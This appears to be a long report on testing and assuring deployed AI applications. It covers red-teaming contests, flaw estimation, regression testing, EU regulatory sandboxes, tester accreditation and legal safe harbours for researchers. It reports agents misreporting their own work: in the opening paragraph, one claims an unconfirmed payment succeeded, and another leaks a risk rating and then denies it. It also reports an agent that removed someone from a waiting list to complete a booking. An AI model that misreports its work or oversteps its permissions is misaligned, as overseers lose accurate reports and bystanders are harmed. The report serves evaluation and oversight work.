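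Agents' reports of their own work were unreliable. One agent said that a flight payment had gone through while the browser still showed the payment page, then added the unconfirmed flights to a real calendar. Another noted that it must not reveal a customer's internal risk rating, revealed it to the customer, and reported that it had not. A judge that read only the agents' final messages would have passed both.

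Attackers' success also depends on language. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) covers a January 2026 contest in which more than 80 experts from 14 Asia-Pacific countries tried to extract secrets from seven simulated applications. Its results are first-hand evidence about applications rather than bare models. Attacks that exploit how a model splits text into fragments succeeded 21.6% of the time in English and 52.5% in regional languages. Attacks that rely on social and cultural norms were more successful in English, at 37.6%, than in regional languages, at 26.3%. Participants attempted the same seven challenges in English and in regional languages, so practice on one version may have helped with the other. Vietnamese participants found a weakness quickly, but their approach worked much less well on applications in other languages, such as Malay.

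The network has since turned to writing guidance. It completed its first best-practice document at a meeting in Seoul in July 2026 and plans to pay particular attention to agents in the next ones, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

### Estimating the flaws nobody found

A hospital can use the overlap between two teams' findings to estimate how much they both missed. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then check what share of a second catch is marked.

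Suppose one team finds 40 flaws in the hospital chatbot. A second team, working separately, finds 30, of which 12 are also on the first team's list. The second team therefore found 12 of the first team's 40 flaws, or 30%. If it found 30% of all flaws, its own 30 must be 30% of the total:

40 × 30 / 12 = 100.

Together the teams found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different flaws, so very roughly an estimated 42 remain. Chapman's version of the formula, which corrects for small samples, gives a total of 97 flaws with a 95% interval of about 65 to 129, which would leave between 7 and 71 unfound.

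The method assumes that the second team is no more likely to find a flaw the first team found than one it missed. That assumption fails if both teams look in the same easy places. Suppose the chatbot has 200 flaws, 50 easy to find and 150 hard. The first team finds 30 easy flaws and 10 hard ones, and the second finds 20 easy and 10 hard. They share 12 of the easy flaws and probably at most one of the hard ones, because each team found so few of those. If they share no hard flaws, the counts are again 40, 30 and 12, and the formula again estimates 100 flaws in total. That would leave 42 still to be found, but 142 actually remain.

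Applying the formula to each group separately would help. For the easy flaws it gives 30 × 20 / 12 = 50, which is correct. For the hard ones the overlap is zero, so the formula gives no estimate, and the hospital learns that it does not know how many there are. This is more useful than a false total of 100. The method works only if someone can sort the flaws sensibly, for example by whether they involve the filter, retrieval or calculations. It also cannot count flaws that neither team could have found, such as wrong doses for children when nobody on either team knows the right ones.

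The estimate can also be too high. If one team attacks the filter while the other checks doses, they will share few findings even if each has found nearly everything in its own area. The same happens if the teams describe one flaw so differently that nobody notices the match. The hospital should give both teams the same scope, let them work without seeing each other's results, and have one person merge the duplicates. If the teams tend to test in similar ways, it should treat the estimate as a minimum.

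### When everyone has the same blind spot

Two teams or two hospitals that use the same testbed are likely to have similar habits. Vij and colleagues acknowledge that no benchmark can cover every topic. A set of prompts translated into ten languages will have the same omissions in all ten. If every hospital relies on the same test, a fault the test misses can reach all of them.

Suppose a shared test has a 30% chance of missing a fault that ten hospitals' chatbots share. If all ten hospitals use that test, there is a 30% chance that nobody finds the fault. If each hospital instead ran its own equally good, independent test, an average of three would still miss the fault, but the chance that all ten would miss it is 0.3^10, or about 1 in 170,000. Any hospital that found it could warn the rest. Real tests are never fully independent, since testers download the same benchmarks and use the same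 few models to write prompts, so the actual advantage of variety is smaller.

Defenders of shared tests can reply that most of the ten hospitals would not write their own test. If only three would, the other seven are certain to miss the fault, and an average of 7.9 of the ten go live with it, compared with 3 under the shared test. The three separate tests are still more likely to uncover the fault somewhere (97% against 70%), but this helps the other seven only if they hear about it. A shared test is therefore clearly better than no test, and hospitals without their own testers gain most from it. However, the three capable hospitals may rely on the shared test and stop testing for themselves.

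A mixed design can keep a common minimum standard while preserving some variety in the tests. In a hypothetical set of 300 cases, hospitals could share 100, such as questions on doses where every hospital follows the same national guideline. Another 150 could come from the hospital's own documents, tools and staff, although the Singapore pilot's shortage of test data suggests that these would be the hardest to obtain. The last 50 could come from testers who have not seen the other 250 and may try whatever they like. Any problems they find should go into the shared set the following year, so that other hospitals can test for them too.

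This design limits comparison between hospitals, since their chatbots can be ranked against each other only on the 100 common cases. Singapore AISI lists comparing results across deployments as an unsolved problem. For most hospitals, though, finding faults in their own chatbot matters more than knowing its rank, so giving two thirds of the cases to tailored and free-form testing seems reasonable.

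Monitoring after release can catch combinations that nobody thought to test, but a random sample will catch the rare ones slowly. If a combination accounts for one question in a thousand, a pharmacist who marks ten random answers a day will see it about once every 100 days. At 10,000 chats a day, it will have come up about 1,000 times by then. The hospital should therefore oversample unusual cases, such as questions in less common languages, and adjust for this when it calculates the overall failure rate. At first, it should also review every payment before the money leaves, because a wrong payment found a month later may be impossible to recover.

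### Silent updates and retesting

A developer can change a hosted foundation model without changing its name, and the hospital may not hear about it. The simplest protection is a contract that fixes a dated version of the model and requires notice before the developer withdraws it. If the developer refuses, the hospital can check for changes by regularly running a regression set, which is a fixed list of questions, and comparing the results with earlier ones.

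Suppose the chatbot fails 4 of 200 such questions one week and 12 the next. It now fails ten questions that it used to answer correctly and passes two that it used to fail. If nothing had changed, ten or more of those twelve switches would be for the worse only about 2% of the time, so the hospital should investigate, but it should not shut the chatbot down on this evidence alone. A nightly check with a 2% false-alarm rate would raise about seven false alarms a year, and the hospital could easily rule out most of them by rerunning the questions. The statistical method that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used to detect a swapped model could help explain the remaining alarms.

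A regression set can reveal that something changed, but it covers only a small part of the chatbot's behaviour. The builder may also gradually tune the application to pass it. Singapore AISI recommends preparing these sets before release, along with rules on when to reassess the application. The hospital's rules might look like this:

| Trigger | What to test again |
|---|---|
| New foundation model, announced or suspected | Everything, including the judge's error rates on the new model's answers |
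| Edited instructions or filters | Harmful content, attacks and refusals of legitimate questions |
| New or reformatted documents | Retrieval, and questions on the topics concerned |
| New tool or wider permission | Every action it allows, in a simulated environment, before staff get access |
| New group of users or new language | The main risks for that group, with a judge checked in that language |
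| Newly published attack | The attack and several variations of it |
| Serious failure in use | The failed case, similar cases, and the full regression set after the repair |
| No known change for six months | The regression set and a fresh sample of real questions |

The list would have helped the hospital in Southeast Asia whose pharmacy switched to PDF files. Testing retrieval after the switch would have revealed the problem before staff had to rely on attachments.

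Hospitals can also share the work of watching for silent updates. If 50 hospitals use the same hosted model, a testbed's host can run one regression set on the model every night and alert all 50 when the results change. Each hospital would still have to test its own documents, filters and tools, because an update that improves the model's average score can break instructions one builder wrote for the old version.

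## Regulatory sandboxes and the legal effect of testing

A hospital that retests its chatbot after every change learns how the chatbot behaves, but not how a regulator will treat the firm that built it. Even if the chatbot answers 3,000 questions without an error, the managers might not know whether software that calculates doses counts as a medical device, or whether the firm may use nurses' real questions to improve the chatbot. The test results are technical evidence, whereas legal assurance, such as a written opinion or a promise not to impose a fine, is a reason to expect a regulator to act in a certain way.

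A product can have technical assurance without legal assurance, or the reverse. A chatbot may be accurate but unlawful because its builder used patients' records without permission, or it may have all its legal paperwork in order but confuse adults' doses with children's. Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox produces technical evidence but no regulatory certainty. Regulatory sandboxes mainly offer legal assurance, though less than their name suggests.

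### From application to exit report

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened the first regulatory sandbox for financial technology in 2016. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025) traces the idea to Mark Walport, the UK government's chief scientific adviser, who based it on clinical trials of medicines. Regulators around the world copied it in different forms. Some suspend rules during a trial, some lend equipment or data, and some only give legal advice. France's data protection authority calls its scheme a "sandbox" but not a "regulatory sandbox", because it cannot suspend the law.

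The EU's AI Act provides for sandboxes that offer advice and, where useful, testing. They are for providers, and the provider of the hospital chatbot is the software firm that puts it on the market. The firm's time in a sandbox would go roughly like this:

1. The firm applies to its national authority, alone or together with the hospital. The authority must reply within three months, according to the copy of Article 58 on the website of the law firm Mishcon de Reya. It favours projects that raise a difficult legal question, teach regulators something about the sector, benefit the public and involve something new.
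2. The firm and the authority agree on a plan with objectives, a timetable, methods and safeguards. The plan might put the chatbot on two wards for eight weeks, have a pharmacist check every dose before a nurse gives it, and end the trial if a dangerous answer gets past the pharmacist.
3. The firm develops or tests the chatbot while the authority advises and supervises. The data protection authority takes part if the project uses personal data. If a serious risk appears and nobody can reduce it, the sandbox authority can suspend the tests or end the firm's participation.
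4. The authority writes an exit report on the activities, the results and the lessons. The firm can also ask for written proof of what it completed.

The European Commission set the selection criteria in rules adopted on 10 November 2026. According to the recitals in Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2026/2487* (2026), small firms and public bodies take part free of charge unless exceptional costs arise, and authorities may charge others no more than the actual cost. The December 2025 draft limited entry to systems that were not yet on the market or were undergoing significant modification, according to CADE's *The European Commission launches consultation on draft rules for AI regulatory sandboxes*. Under that limit, a chatbot that staff already use could enter only during a major upgrade.

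### What the AI Act promises participants

The main terms are in Article 57. The table follows the amended text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*.

| Question | Rule |
|---|---|
| Who must set up a sandbox? | Every member state, alone, jointly with others, or by joining an existing sandbox that gives it equivalent coverage |
| By when? | 2 August 2027 |
| What can a provider do with the exit report? | Use it as evidence of compliance. Assessors and market regulators must take it "positively into account" and speed up their checks "to a reasonable extent" |
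| Who else can read it? | The Commission and the AI Board (a body of member states' representatives) if the provider agrees; the public only if the provider and the authority both agree |
| When does the authority waive fines? | When the provider keeps to the plan and the terms, and follows the authority's guidance in good faith |
| What liability remains? | Full liability under ordinary law for damage that the experiment causes to third parties |

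The deadline was originally 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it by a year. The official text on EUR-Lex also allows the AI Office, part of the Commission, to open an EU-level sandbox. That sandbox would mostly serve companies that develop both an application and its underlying foundation model, so a small builder that uses another company's model would normally go to a national one.

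In August 2025, only Spain had a working sandbox. Five other member states were setting one up and four had said they intended to, according to figures from Ahern that the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) repeated in April. Shaping Tomorrow's *The Empty Sandbox* (2026) adds that sixteen had communicated no plans, which leaves one of the 27 unaccounted for. The count is more than a year old, so other sandboxes may have opened since.

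The waiver of fines may protect firms less than it seems to. Most of the Act's duties begin when a system goes on the market, and a firm in a sandbox has not reached that point. Ahern thinks the relevant duties do apply inside the sandbox, since there would otherwise be nothing to waive. Data protection law more clearly applies there, because it takes effect as soon as the firm processes personal data. If the data protection authority helped to supervise the project and gave guidance, Article 57 rules out fines under that law too. But the AI Act also states that, with a few exceptions, it does not affect data protection law, so a firm cannot be certain that a court would uphold this part of the waiver.

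### Legal guidance with little testing

An exit report may contain few test results. Under the recitals to the November rules, participants should focus on issues that create legal uncertainty, and authorities are only encouraged to offer test infrastructure or refer participants to it. An authority could spend three months deciding whether the hospital chatbot is a medical device without anyone testing its answers about doses. That decision would be worthwhile because it determines which rules the firm must follow and who checks its work, but it would put no bound on the chatbot's failure rate.

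Singh and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in their comparison of test environments. They say regulatory sandboxes offer supervised pilots, a documented process and a way for regulators to learn, but not technical validation or assurance that a system is safe to deploy. Ahern expects sandboxes to suit products that are nearly ready for the market, so the work will probably be largely about risk management and documentation.

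The EU has separate testing and experimentation facilities for the technical work. The Commission and member states jointly fund four of them, one each for healthcare, manufacturing, food and farming, and cities. They give companies access to realistic sites, equipment and specialists, which a market regulator is unlikely to have. But a firm that tests its chatbot at the healthcare facility gets no exit report and no waiver of fines, because Article 57 reserves both for sandbox participants.

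The November rules are meant to connect the two. Under these rules, authorities are to cooperate with the facilities where appropriate and supervise sandbox projects that take place there. The facility could then measure how often the chatbot gets doses wrong, and the authority could explain what the law requires the firm to do about it.

The Act also lets providers test high-risk systems on real users outside a sandbox for six months, renewable once. The Act classes systems as high-risk if they could seriously affect health, safety or fundamental rights. Testing outside a sandbox may be quicker, but the authority inspects rather than advises, and it writes no exit report.

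### Spain, the UK and Hong Kong

Spain's sandbox has hosted 12 high-risk systems, according to Shaping Tomorrow. In its first call for participants, innovation or technical complexity counted for 20% of an applicant's marks. Ahern reports that Spain planned to publish the technical guides written in the sandbox and to use the first group's results for a report on best practice. Such guides can help firms that never took part. A hospital could use them to learn how to comply with the Act, but they would not include evidence of how well any of the 12 systems worked.

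Two financial regulators have focused more on testing applications. The FCA's AI Live Testing is for firms that are ready to use an AI application with real customers. In December 2025 the FCA named the first participants, including NatWest, Monzo and Santander. FCA staff advise them, and Advai, the firm that attacked CheckMate's service in the Singapore pilot, provides technical support. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority runs its generative AI sandbox with Cyberport, a government-owned technology hub that supplies computing power. The first round, announced in December 2024, covered 15 uses at ten banks, in areas such as risk management, fraud detection and customer service.

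Of the three schemes, Spain's provides an interpretation of a new law, the UK's adds an outside tester, and Hong Kong's adds a place to run the application. The two financial regulators supervise banks permanently, so they can ask about an application long after its trial. An authority under the AI Act may have much less contact with a software firm after writing the exit report.

Evidence that sandboxes work is limited even in finance, where regulators have run them for a decade. Ahern cites studies that found more venture investment in financial technology where a regulator had introduced a sandbox, but regulators may open sandboxes in places where investment is already growing. Policymakers' reports on whether sandboxes increase competition are mixed, and neither investment nor competition shows whether the products were safe.

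### Capacity, coordination and appeal

Ahern criticises the EU's plan mainly on capacity, coordination and appeal to providers. Sandboxes need staff who understand AI, product law and fundamental rights, and these staff spend a lot of time on each participant. If all 27 member states each ran a sandbox as large as Spain's, they would together handle 324 systems. Experience in finance suggests that advice centres can help many more small firms than sandboxes can, and sooner.

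Member states can reply that they may pool their staff in joint sandboxes, and that published guides extend the benefit to other suppliers. This answers only part of the criticism, because every hospital supplier can learn from a guide what records to keep, but none can use it to settle a question that depends on how one chatbot works.

Poor coordination between national authorities would let providers choose the most lenient sandbox. For example, if one country's authority accepts a dose calculator with an on-screen warning while another requires a pharmacist to approve each dose, a firm could use the first country's sandbox and then sell its product across the EU. The European Parliamentary Research Service warns that such choices could make enforcement inconsistent.

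The Commission responded with the November rules, which set common selection criteria, require authorities to use any available common templates, and are meant to get authorities to recognise each other's results. Member states have also agreed on common principles for regulatory sandboxes in all fields, which the Commission had proposed in September as a non-binding recommendation, as The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026) reported on 4 December. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, sees the proposal as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up, not only as administrative coordination. Common forms and principles should reduce the differences between sandboxes, but two authorities can still interpret the law differently when filling in the same form.

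Attracting providers is the hardest of the three problems to solve. A participant shows its product to the body that may later investigate it, gets little relief from the rules, and leaves without a presumption of conformity. Under that presumption, authorities treat a product as compliant unless someone shows otherwise. A firm can gain it by following the EU's harmonised standards.

The 2026 amendments may also have weakened the incentive to join a sandbox. Duties for high-risk systems in sensitive uses such as recruitment now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices start on 2 August 2028. A system that is lawfully on the market before the relevant date can generally stay there without meeting the new duties until its design changes significantly. A firm that wants to launch quickly may therefore choose to release its system before that date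 instead of joining a sandbox.

Supporters reply that a sandbox gives small firms free advice they could not otherwise afford, directly from the authority that enforces the law. A firm that worries about missing a risk a court would later call foreseeable can also ask the authority about it. Luxembourg plans to offer participants an "assurance of compliance" but leave formal certification to notified bodies, the organisations that carry out official assessments.

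Some scholars would go further and attach a presumption of conformity to the exit report. This would save firms from repeating work, but critics of financial sandboxes warn of "risk-washing", where participation makes a product look safer than it is. The critics have the better argument as long as an authority can write an exit report without thorough technical tests. A presumption might be reasonable for specific requirements that a testing facility had checked on an identified version of the product.

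### A good report, then an injury

Suppose the hospital chatbot completes its trial on two adult wards. Pharmacists check 300 dosing answers and find no errors, and the authority writes a favourable exit report. The firm completes the legal checks and launches the chatbot. Five months later, the hospital adds its children's guideline to the chatbot without retesting it. The chatbot gives a nurse the adult dose for a child, who suffers kidney damage.

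The report may have been entirely accurate, because the 300 answers concerned adults and an earlier version of the documents. The important question now is who can use the report and for what purpose.

| Party | Can use the report to | Cannot treat it as |
|---|---|---|
| Software firm | Support its case that it complied with the Act and tested with care | Immunity from the family's claim |
| Notified body or market regulator | Shorten its own checks | A replacement for those checks |
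| Hospital | Learn which version, users and patients the trial covered | Official approval to switch the chatbot on |
| Another hospital | Decide what it still has to test | Evidence about its own documents and staff |
| The child's family | Show what the firm knew about the chatbot's limits | Proof that the chatbot was defective |

The family can sue whatever the report's conclusions. Under Article 57, providers remain liable for damage during a sandbox trial and have no protection from such claims afterwards. If the claim depends on fault, the firm can cite the report as evidence of care, but the family can cite it too if it included a warning that nobody had tested children's doses and the firm failed to pass that warning on. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive expressly covers software. Product liability claims do not require fault, so careful testing helps the firm less. The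 court would ask whether the product was as safe as people were entitled to expect. The hospital may also be liable because it changed the documents without retesting.

The authority could not have fined the firm under the AI Act if the injury had happened on a trial ward while the firm was following the plan and the authority's guidance, although the family could still have claimed compensation. The firm would be unwise to expect the same protection from fines five months after launch, because it depends on following the plan, which has ended and never covered children.

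The authority also has a conflict of interest. It keeps all its powers over the chatbot, but an investigation might reveal that its own advice was poor. It should give the case to staff who did not work on the sandbox project, or to another regulator.

The hospital could have protected itself best before the purchase, through its contract with the firm. Article 57 gives the hospital no right to see the exit report, so the contract should have required the firm to hand over the full report, including the plan, the test results and any warnings. The contract should also have specified who must retest the chatbot when either side changes it.

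## Independence, competence and legal protection of testers

A hospital's contract with a software firm can require the firm to commission a new test after every change. But if the firm also picks the tester, pays for the test, decides what to test and keeps the report, the hospital will learn only what the firm wants it to know. An outside tester is one that neither built nor deployed the application. How independent it is depends partly on who chooses it, who pays it, who sets the scope of the test, and who can suppress the result.

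| Tester | Who chooses? | Who pays? | Who sets the scope? | Who can suppress the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm hired by the deployer | The deployer | The deployer | The deployer, often on the firm's advice | The deployer, if the contract says so |
| Firm matched through Singapore's Sandbox | The AI Verify Foundation introduces the two sides, who then have to agree | The deployer, perhaps with a subsidy | The deployer and the firm, using common guidance | The deployer and the firm, since scores stay private by default |
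| Government laboratory, such as NIST | The builder can only take it or leave it | Mostly taxpayers | The laboratory | The laboratory, though NIST's AITE posts every result |
| Bounty hunter | The hunter volunteers, and the host may screen | The host, for findings it accepts | The host's rules | The host, if its rules restrict publication |

Who chooses the tester matters even if every tester is honest. Suppose that half the firms on the market miss a certain serious fault 10% of the time and the other half miss it 50% of the time. A host that assigns firms at random will miss the fault 30% of the time. If buyers know the firms' reputations, a builder that wants a pass will hire a firm that misses the fault 50% of the time, and a hospital that wants to find it will hire one that misses it only 10%.

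A firm hired by the hospital can therefore serve it well before the purchase, even though the hospital controls everything in the first row. That control becomes a problem once the managers have announced the launch, because a bad report would then embarrass them. Government laboratories have conflicts too, since one that tests a public hospital's chatbot works for the same government as the hospital.

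Outside testers can have little independence from the developer whose systems they test. OpenAI selects the members of its external red-teaming network, commissions their work and decides who gets which task, and some members work as little as five to ten hours a year, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*.

The power to suppress results is probably the most damaging of the four for a buyer who has to rely on someone else's test. The buyer can spot a narrow scope or an obscure tester by reading a full report, but may never learn that a suppressed report existed.

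The law can require a company to have an independent examination. An Illinois law signed in July 2026, SB 315, is the first state law in the US to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). It applies to developers of the most advanced models, so it does not cover most applications. The developer of the hospital chatbot's foundation model might need an audit, but the small firm that built the chatbot would not.

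### Accrediting the testers

An independent tester may still lack the skill to test well. When Singapore announced its AI Tester Accreditation Programme on 18 May 2026, the AI Verify Foundation said businesses struggled to find capable testing firms because nobody had clearly defined what made one qualified, according to Singapore's Economic Development Board (EDB, 2026). The programme grew out of the Sandbox and launched on 14 October. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (Chee, 2026) lists the first five accredited firms: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. AIDX and Vulcan had already tested several of the applications in the pilot and the Sandbox.

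The foundation uses guidelines such as IMDA's Starter Kit to check each testing service that a firm claims to offer. It also examines the firm's track record, finances and capacity, whether its real abilities match its declared business, and its commitment to doing business in Singapore. Firms pay no fee to apply or to hold the accreditation, which lasts 12 months. This makes it easier for small firms to apply, and the foundation does not lose income when it turns a firm away.

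Accreditation covers only the services that the foundation has checked. IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, said that it does not mean a firm can test every type of AI system, as AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) reports. A hospital looking for someone to test a chatbot's answers about doses should therefore check what a firm's accreditation is for. The disclaimers in AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* go further:

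- Accreditation does not guarantee that any system is completely safe.
- An assessment describes the system at the time of the test and does not cover later changes.
- New kinds of risk, differences between deployments, and risks from connecting the system to other companies' products are out of scope.
- The organisation that buys the testing remains responsible for accepting whatever risk is left.

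The third disclaimer matters a great deal to hospitals. Connections to other systems contributed to the failure of the Southeast Asian hospital's chatbot, and the filter fault at DEF CON was also in a connection. A hospital that wants an accredited firm to test the link between its chatbot and its roster software should write that test into the contract.

The criteria published before the launch have two gaps. First, they do not mention testing firms on systems with planted faults. The foundation could hide 20 faults in a dummy chatbot and give each applicant a week to look for them. A firm that found 18 would probably detect between 68% and 99% of similar faults, a wide range but much more informative than a list of past clients. Second, the criteria do not cover who chooses or pays the firm for a particular job, so an accredited tester may be no more independent of the builder than any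 other. A hospital still has to check the tester's independence separately.

CREST, a non-profit body that accredits cybersecurity firms, has a separate accreditation for firms that test the security of AI systems. According to IoT Insider, it covers the competence of individual practitioners and the firm's methods and governance, and firms must produce evidence for their conclusions. It treats the whole system as open to attack, not only the model. A hospital worried about stolen records might prefer a firm with this accreditation, but the accreditation would be weak evidence that the firm can recognise a wrong drug dose.

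### What a common standard would fix

Two accredited firms could still test the same chatbot and produce results that can't be compared. Participants in Singapore's pilot complained about this, and Singapore has since proposed an international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, for testing generative AI systems with text input and output. IMDA and EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) presents the standard as a way to make benchmarking and red-teaming results more reproducible and comparable. The standard is still at an early stage. A working group has prepared a draft, which ISO lists as a technical specification, a type of document it uses for subjects still under development.

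*ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, a proposal that the British standards body BSI published for comment, would give testers common definitions, requirements for what an assessment should cover, methods for interpreting the results, and rules for documenting them. It treats benchmarking and red-teaming as complementary and would describe the strengths and limits of each.

| The standard would make uniform | It would leave to the tester or deployer |
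|---|---|
| Terms and concepts | The questions about one hospital's guidelines |
| The main concerns that an assessment must address | The number of prompts |
| Ways to analyse and interpret results | The pass mark |
| Documentation | Attacks that do not work through prompts |

The proposal expressly leaves out quantitative details such as a minimum number of prompts. That is sensible because applications differ, but it makes results harder to compare. One firm could ask 30 questions and another 3,000, and both would meet the standard, although finding no failures in 30 answers is much weaker evidence than finding none in 3,000. Common documentation would at least let the hospital see the difference.

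Red-teaming under the standard would cover only attacks made through prompts. It would leave out data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from, and model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs that data from the model's responses. The standard also suits a chatbot that answers questions better than an agent that sends refunds, because it focuses on text.

### Examining the people as well as the product

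A test of an application's answers cannot reveal that nobody wanted the application. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University have developed a method for outsiders to examine how an organisation chose, built and runs an AI system, along with what the system produces. They call this assurance, to distinguish it from audits, which in their usage concentrate on results and tend to be punitive. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, describe four components:

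- a table of who is responsible for what at each stage, from the first proposal to monitoring
- interview questions for leaders, designers, developers, deployers, users and the people affected
- a rubric that grades both the process and the outcome of each task as lagging, basic, intermediate or industry-leading
- a template for the report, with recommendations taken from the next level of the rubric

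The assessor interviews people in each role, collects data, code and documents, fills in the rubric, and gives the whole system one of four grades. The lowest is "inadequate access to perform the evaluation". The others mean that the system falls short of basic expectations, meets them without evidence of best practice, or meets best practice. A separate grade for inadequate access is a good idea because it prevents a company from withholding its records and then presenting a limited examination as one that found no problems.

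The researchers tried the method on two systems. They interviewed four people at a large private firm about a tool for tagging business documents, which the firm had already abandoned. One interviewee said that the team had ended up "building something that no one was asking for", and another blamed pressure from the business to show that it was doing something with AI. They also interviewed seven people at a public agency about a tool for allocating housing assistance, which the agency was still testing. One user wanted to know how the tool affected people in need of housing but had no way to find out. Testing the tools' outputs would probably not have revealed either problem. The Southeast Asian hospital might similarly have learned in advance, by interviewing nurses and pharmacists, that staff had little use for its chatbot.

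This is early evidence that the method can uncover problems, but not that it makes systems better. The researchers conducted both trials themselves and used the first to revise the method. They collected no data, performance figures or documentation in either trial, so they tested the half of the method that concerns process but barely tested the half that concerns outcomes. An assessor given so little by a client would arguably have to award the lowest grade.

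They also presented the method to six experts, most of whom found it comprehensive and easy to learn. Three of them suggested changes for companies that build on someone else's model, such as adding a role for the people who integrate it. This would matter for the hospital chatbot, whose builder cannot answer questions about how the developer trained the foundation model. One expert could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to outside assurance, and Kim and colleagues agree that companies currently have little incentive to do so. The accounting profession, which would sell such assurance, helped to pay for the research through PwC, which sponsors a university centre that partly funded it. PwC's Singapore firm is also one of the five accredited testers.

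### Outputs, records and the underlying model

How much any tester can learn depends on access. Suppose a tester asks the hospital chatbot for a patient's name and it replies that it cannot help.

| The tester can see | What the tester learns | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs alone | The chatbot refused | Which layer stopped the request |
| The application's internal records | The input filter blocked the request before the model received it | What the model would have done |
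| The underlying model | Whether the model gives out the name when no filter intervenes, and how likely it is to do so | Whether the other layers work, unless the tester examines them too |

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) describes the problem in the first row. From outside a closed system, a tester often cannot tell whether a filter blocked the request, the model refused it, or the user interface cut off the reply.

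Whether the filter or the model stops an attack affects how long the protection will last. In a hypothetical example, one chatbot's filter misses 2% of attacks, and its model complies with half of those that get through. Another chatbot's filter misses half of all attacks, but its model complies with only 2% of those. Attacks succeed 1% of the time on both, so a tester who sees only outputs would rate them equally safe. If attackers learn a phrasing that always gets past the filters, they will succeed half the time against the first chatbot and 2% of the time against the second.

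Internal records are even more important for agents, because an agent can produce the right result in the wrong way. Chee reports that an agent in Australia, told to book a gym class, found a weakness in the booking system and removed someone else from the waiting list. A tester who saw only the confirmed booking would have passed the agent. IMDA published a new starter kit for testing agents on the day it named the accredited firms. Testers using the kit therefore check which tools an agent used, what information it read, what it decided, and whether it stayed within its permissions.

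Testers can have different levels of access to the model itself. A tester might send it prompts directly, see the probability it assigns to each possible next word, compare it with the version from before safety training, or study a copy that does not change during the test. The probabilities help with rare failures, because a tester can see that a dangerous answer has a one in 10,000 chance without waiting for it to appear.

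AI researchers now broadly agree that deeper access allows better scrutiny, and that secure facilities can provide it with limited risk to security. Ideally, the tester could not copy the model, and the developer could not find out exactly which tests the tester ran. Engineers know how to build much of this, but developers have adopted little of it, and it is still unclear how much access each kind of test requires.

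The hospital and its software firm can give a tester the chatbot's records, but only the model's developer can give access to the internals of a closed model. For an ordinary hospital chatbot, the records will usually be enough to find the faulty layer. The hospital's contract should require the software firm to keep these records and provide them to testers, because the firm cannot produce records it never kept. If the hospital expects to need deeper tests, it can choose a model with open weights, which a tester can download and study without anyone's permission.

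### The legal risk to uninvited testers

Everyone in the first table works by invitation or under published rules. A researcher who tests a product without either is more independent than any of them, but has much less protection. Companies' terms of service commonly forbid trying to get around safeguards, which is what a red-teamer does. A company can close the researcher's account, often without explanation or appeal. It can also sue, and in the United States it might do so under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits unauthorised access to computers, or a section of copyright law that prohibits breaking technical locks.

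Longpre and colleagues knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator reproduced copyrighted images. Lawsuits were a more distant threat, but when OpenAI tried to have a lawsuit by *The New York Times* dismissed, it accused the newspaper of hacking because of the tests the newspaper had run on its model. Researchers told Longpre and colleagues that such risks led people to study milder problems, delay their work, or share findings only with friends. These reports came from informal conversations with people who had gone ahead with their research, so they cannot show how many others gave up.

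The US Justice Department has said since 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. This policy helps someone who finds a login fault in a hospital chatbot, but it may not help someone who shows that the chatbot gives made-up doses. HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that the policy does not necessarily apply to all AI research.

Longpre and colleagues propose that companies make two promises. The legal safe harbour is a promise not to sue people who test in good faith and follow the company's disclosure policy. The company would treat their work as authorised, waive any conflicting terms of service and, if someone else sued them, state publicly that they had acted in good faith. The technical safe harbour is a promise to make all reasonable efforts not to penalise these testers' accounts. The company would either let trusted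 bodies such as universities approve researchers in advance or offer an independent appeal after a suspension.

In return, researchers would stay within the agreed scope, avoid harming users, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for a set period, usually 90 days. If they found someone's private data, they would have to stop, report it and delete their copies. The company could not be the sole judge of good faith, because it could otherwise withdraw its protection from anyone whose findings it disliked. Neither promise would protect researchers from criminal charges, such as charges for generating images that are illegal to possess.

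### Which companies have made the promise

Developers have been slow to adopt these protections. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the 2024 proposal, although the exact scope remained unclear. Meta and Anthropic had safe harbours for conventional security research at the time, but reserved the right to decide who was acting in good faith. In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* found that no major developer of foundation models offered comprehensive protection.

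HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties for other organisations, introduced standard terms for AI research in January 2026. Organisations that adopt them promise not to take legal action against researchers, to grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and to support researchers if others sue them. Under HackerOne's guidance, adopters also cannot decide alone what counts as good faith or withdraw protection retroactively. HackerOne (2026) named no adopters when it announced the terms. HackerOne's older safe harbour for conventional security research is on by default in new programmes, but each organisation has to opt in to the AI version, so researchers need to look for the badge on the organisation's page. The announcement did not mention account suspensions, the subject of the technical safe harbour.

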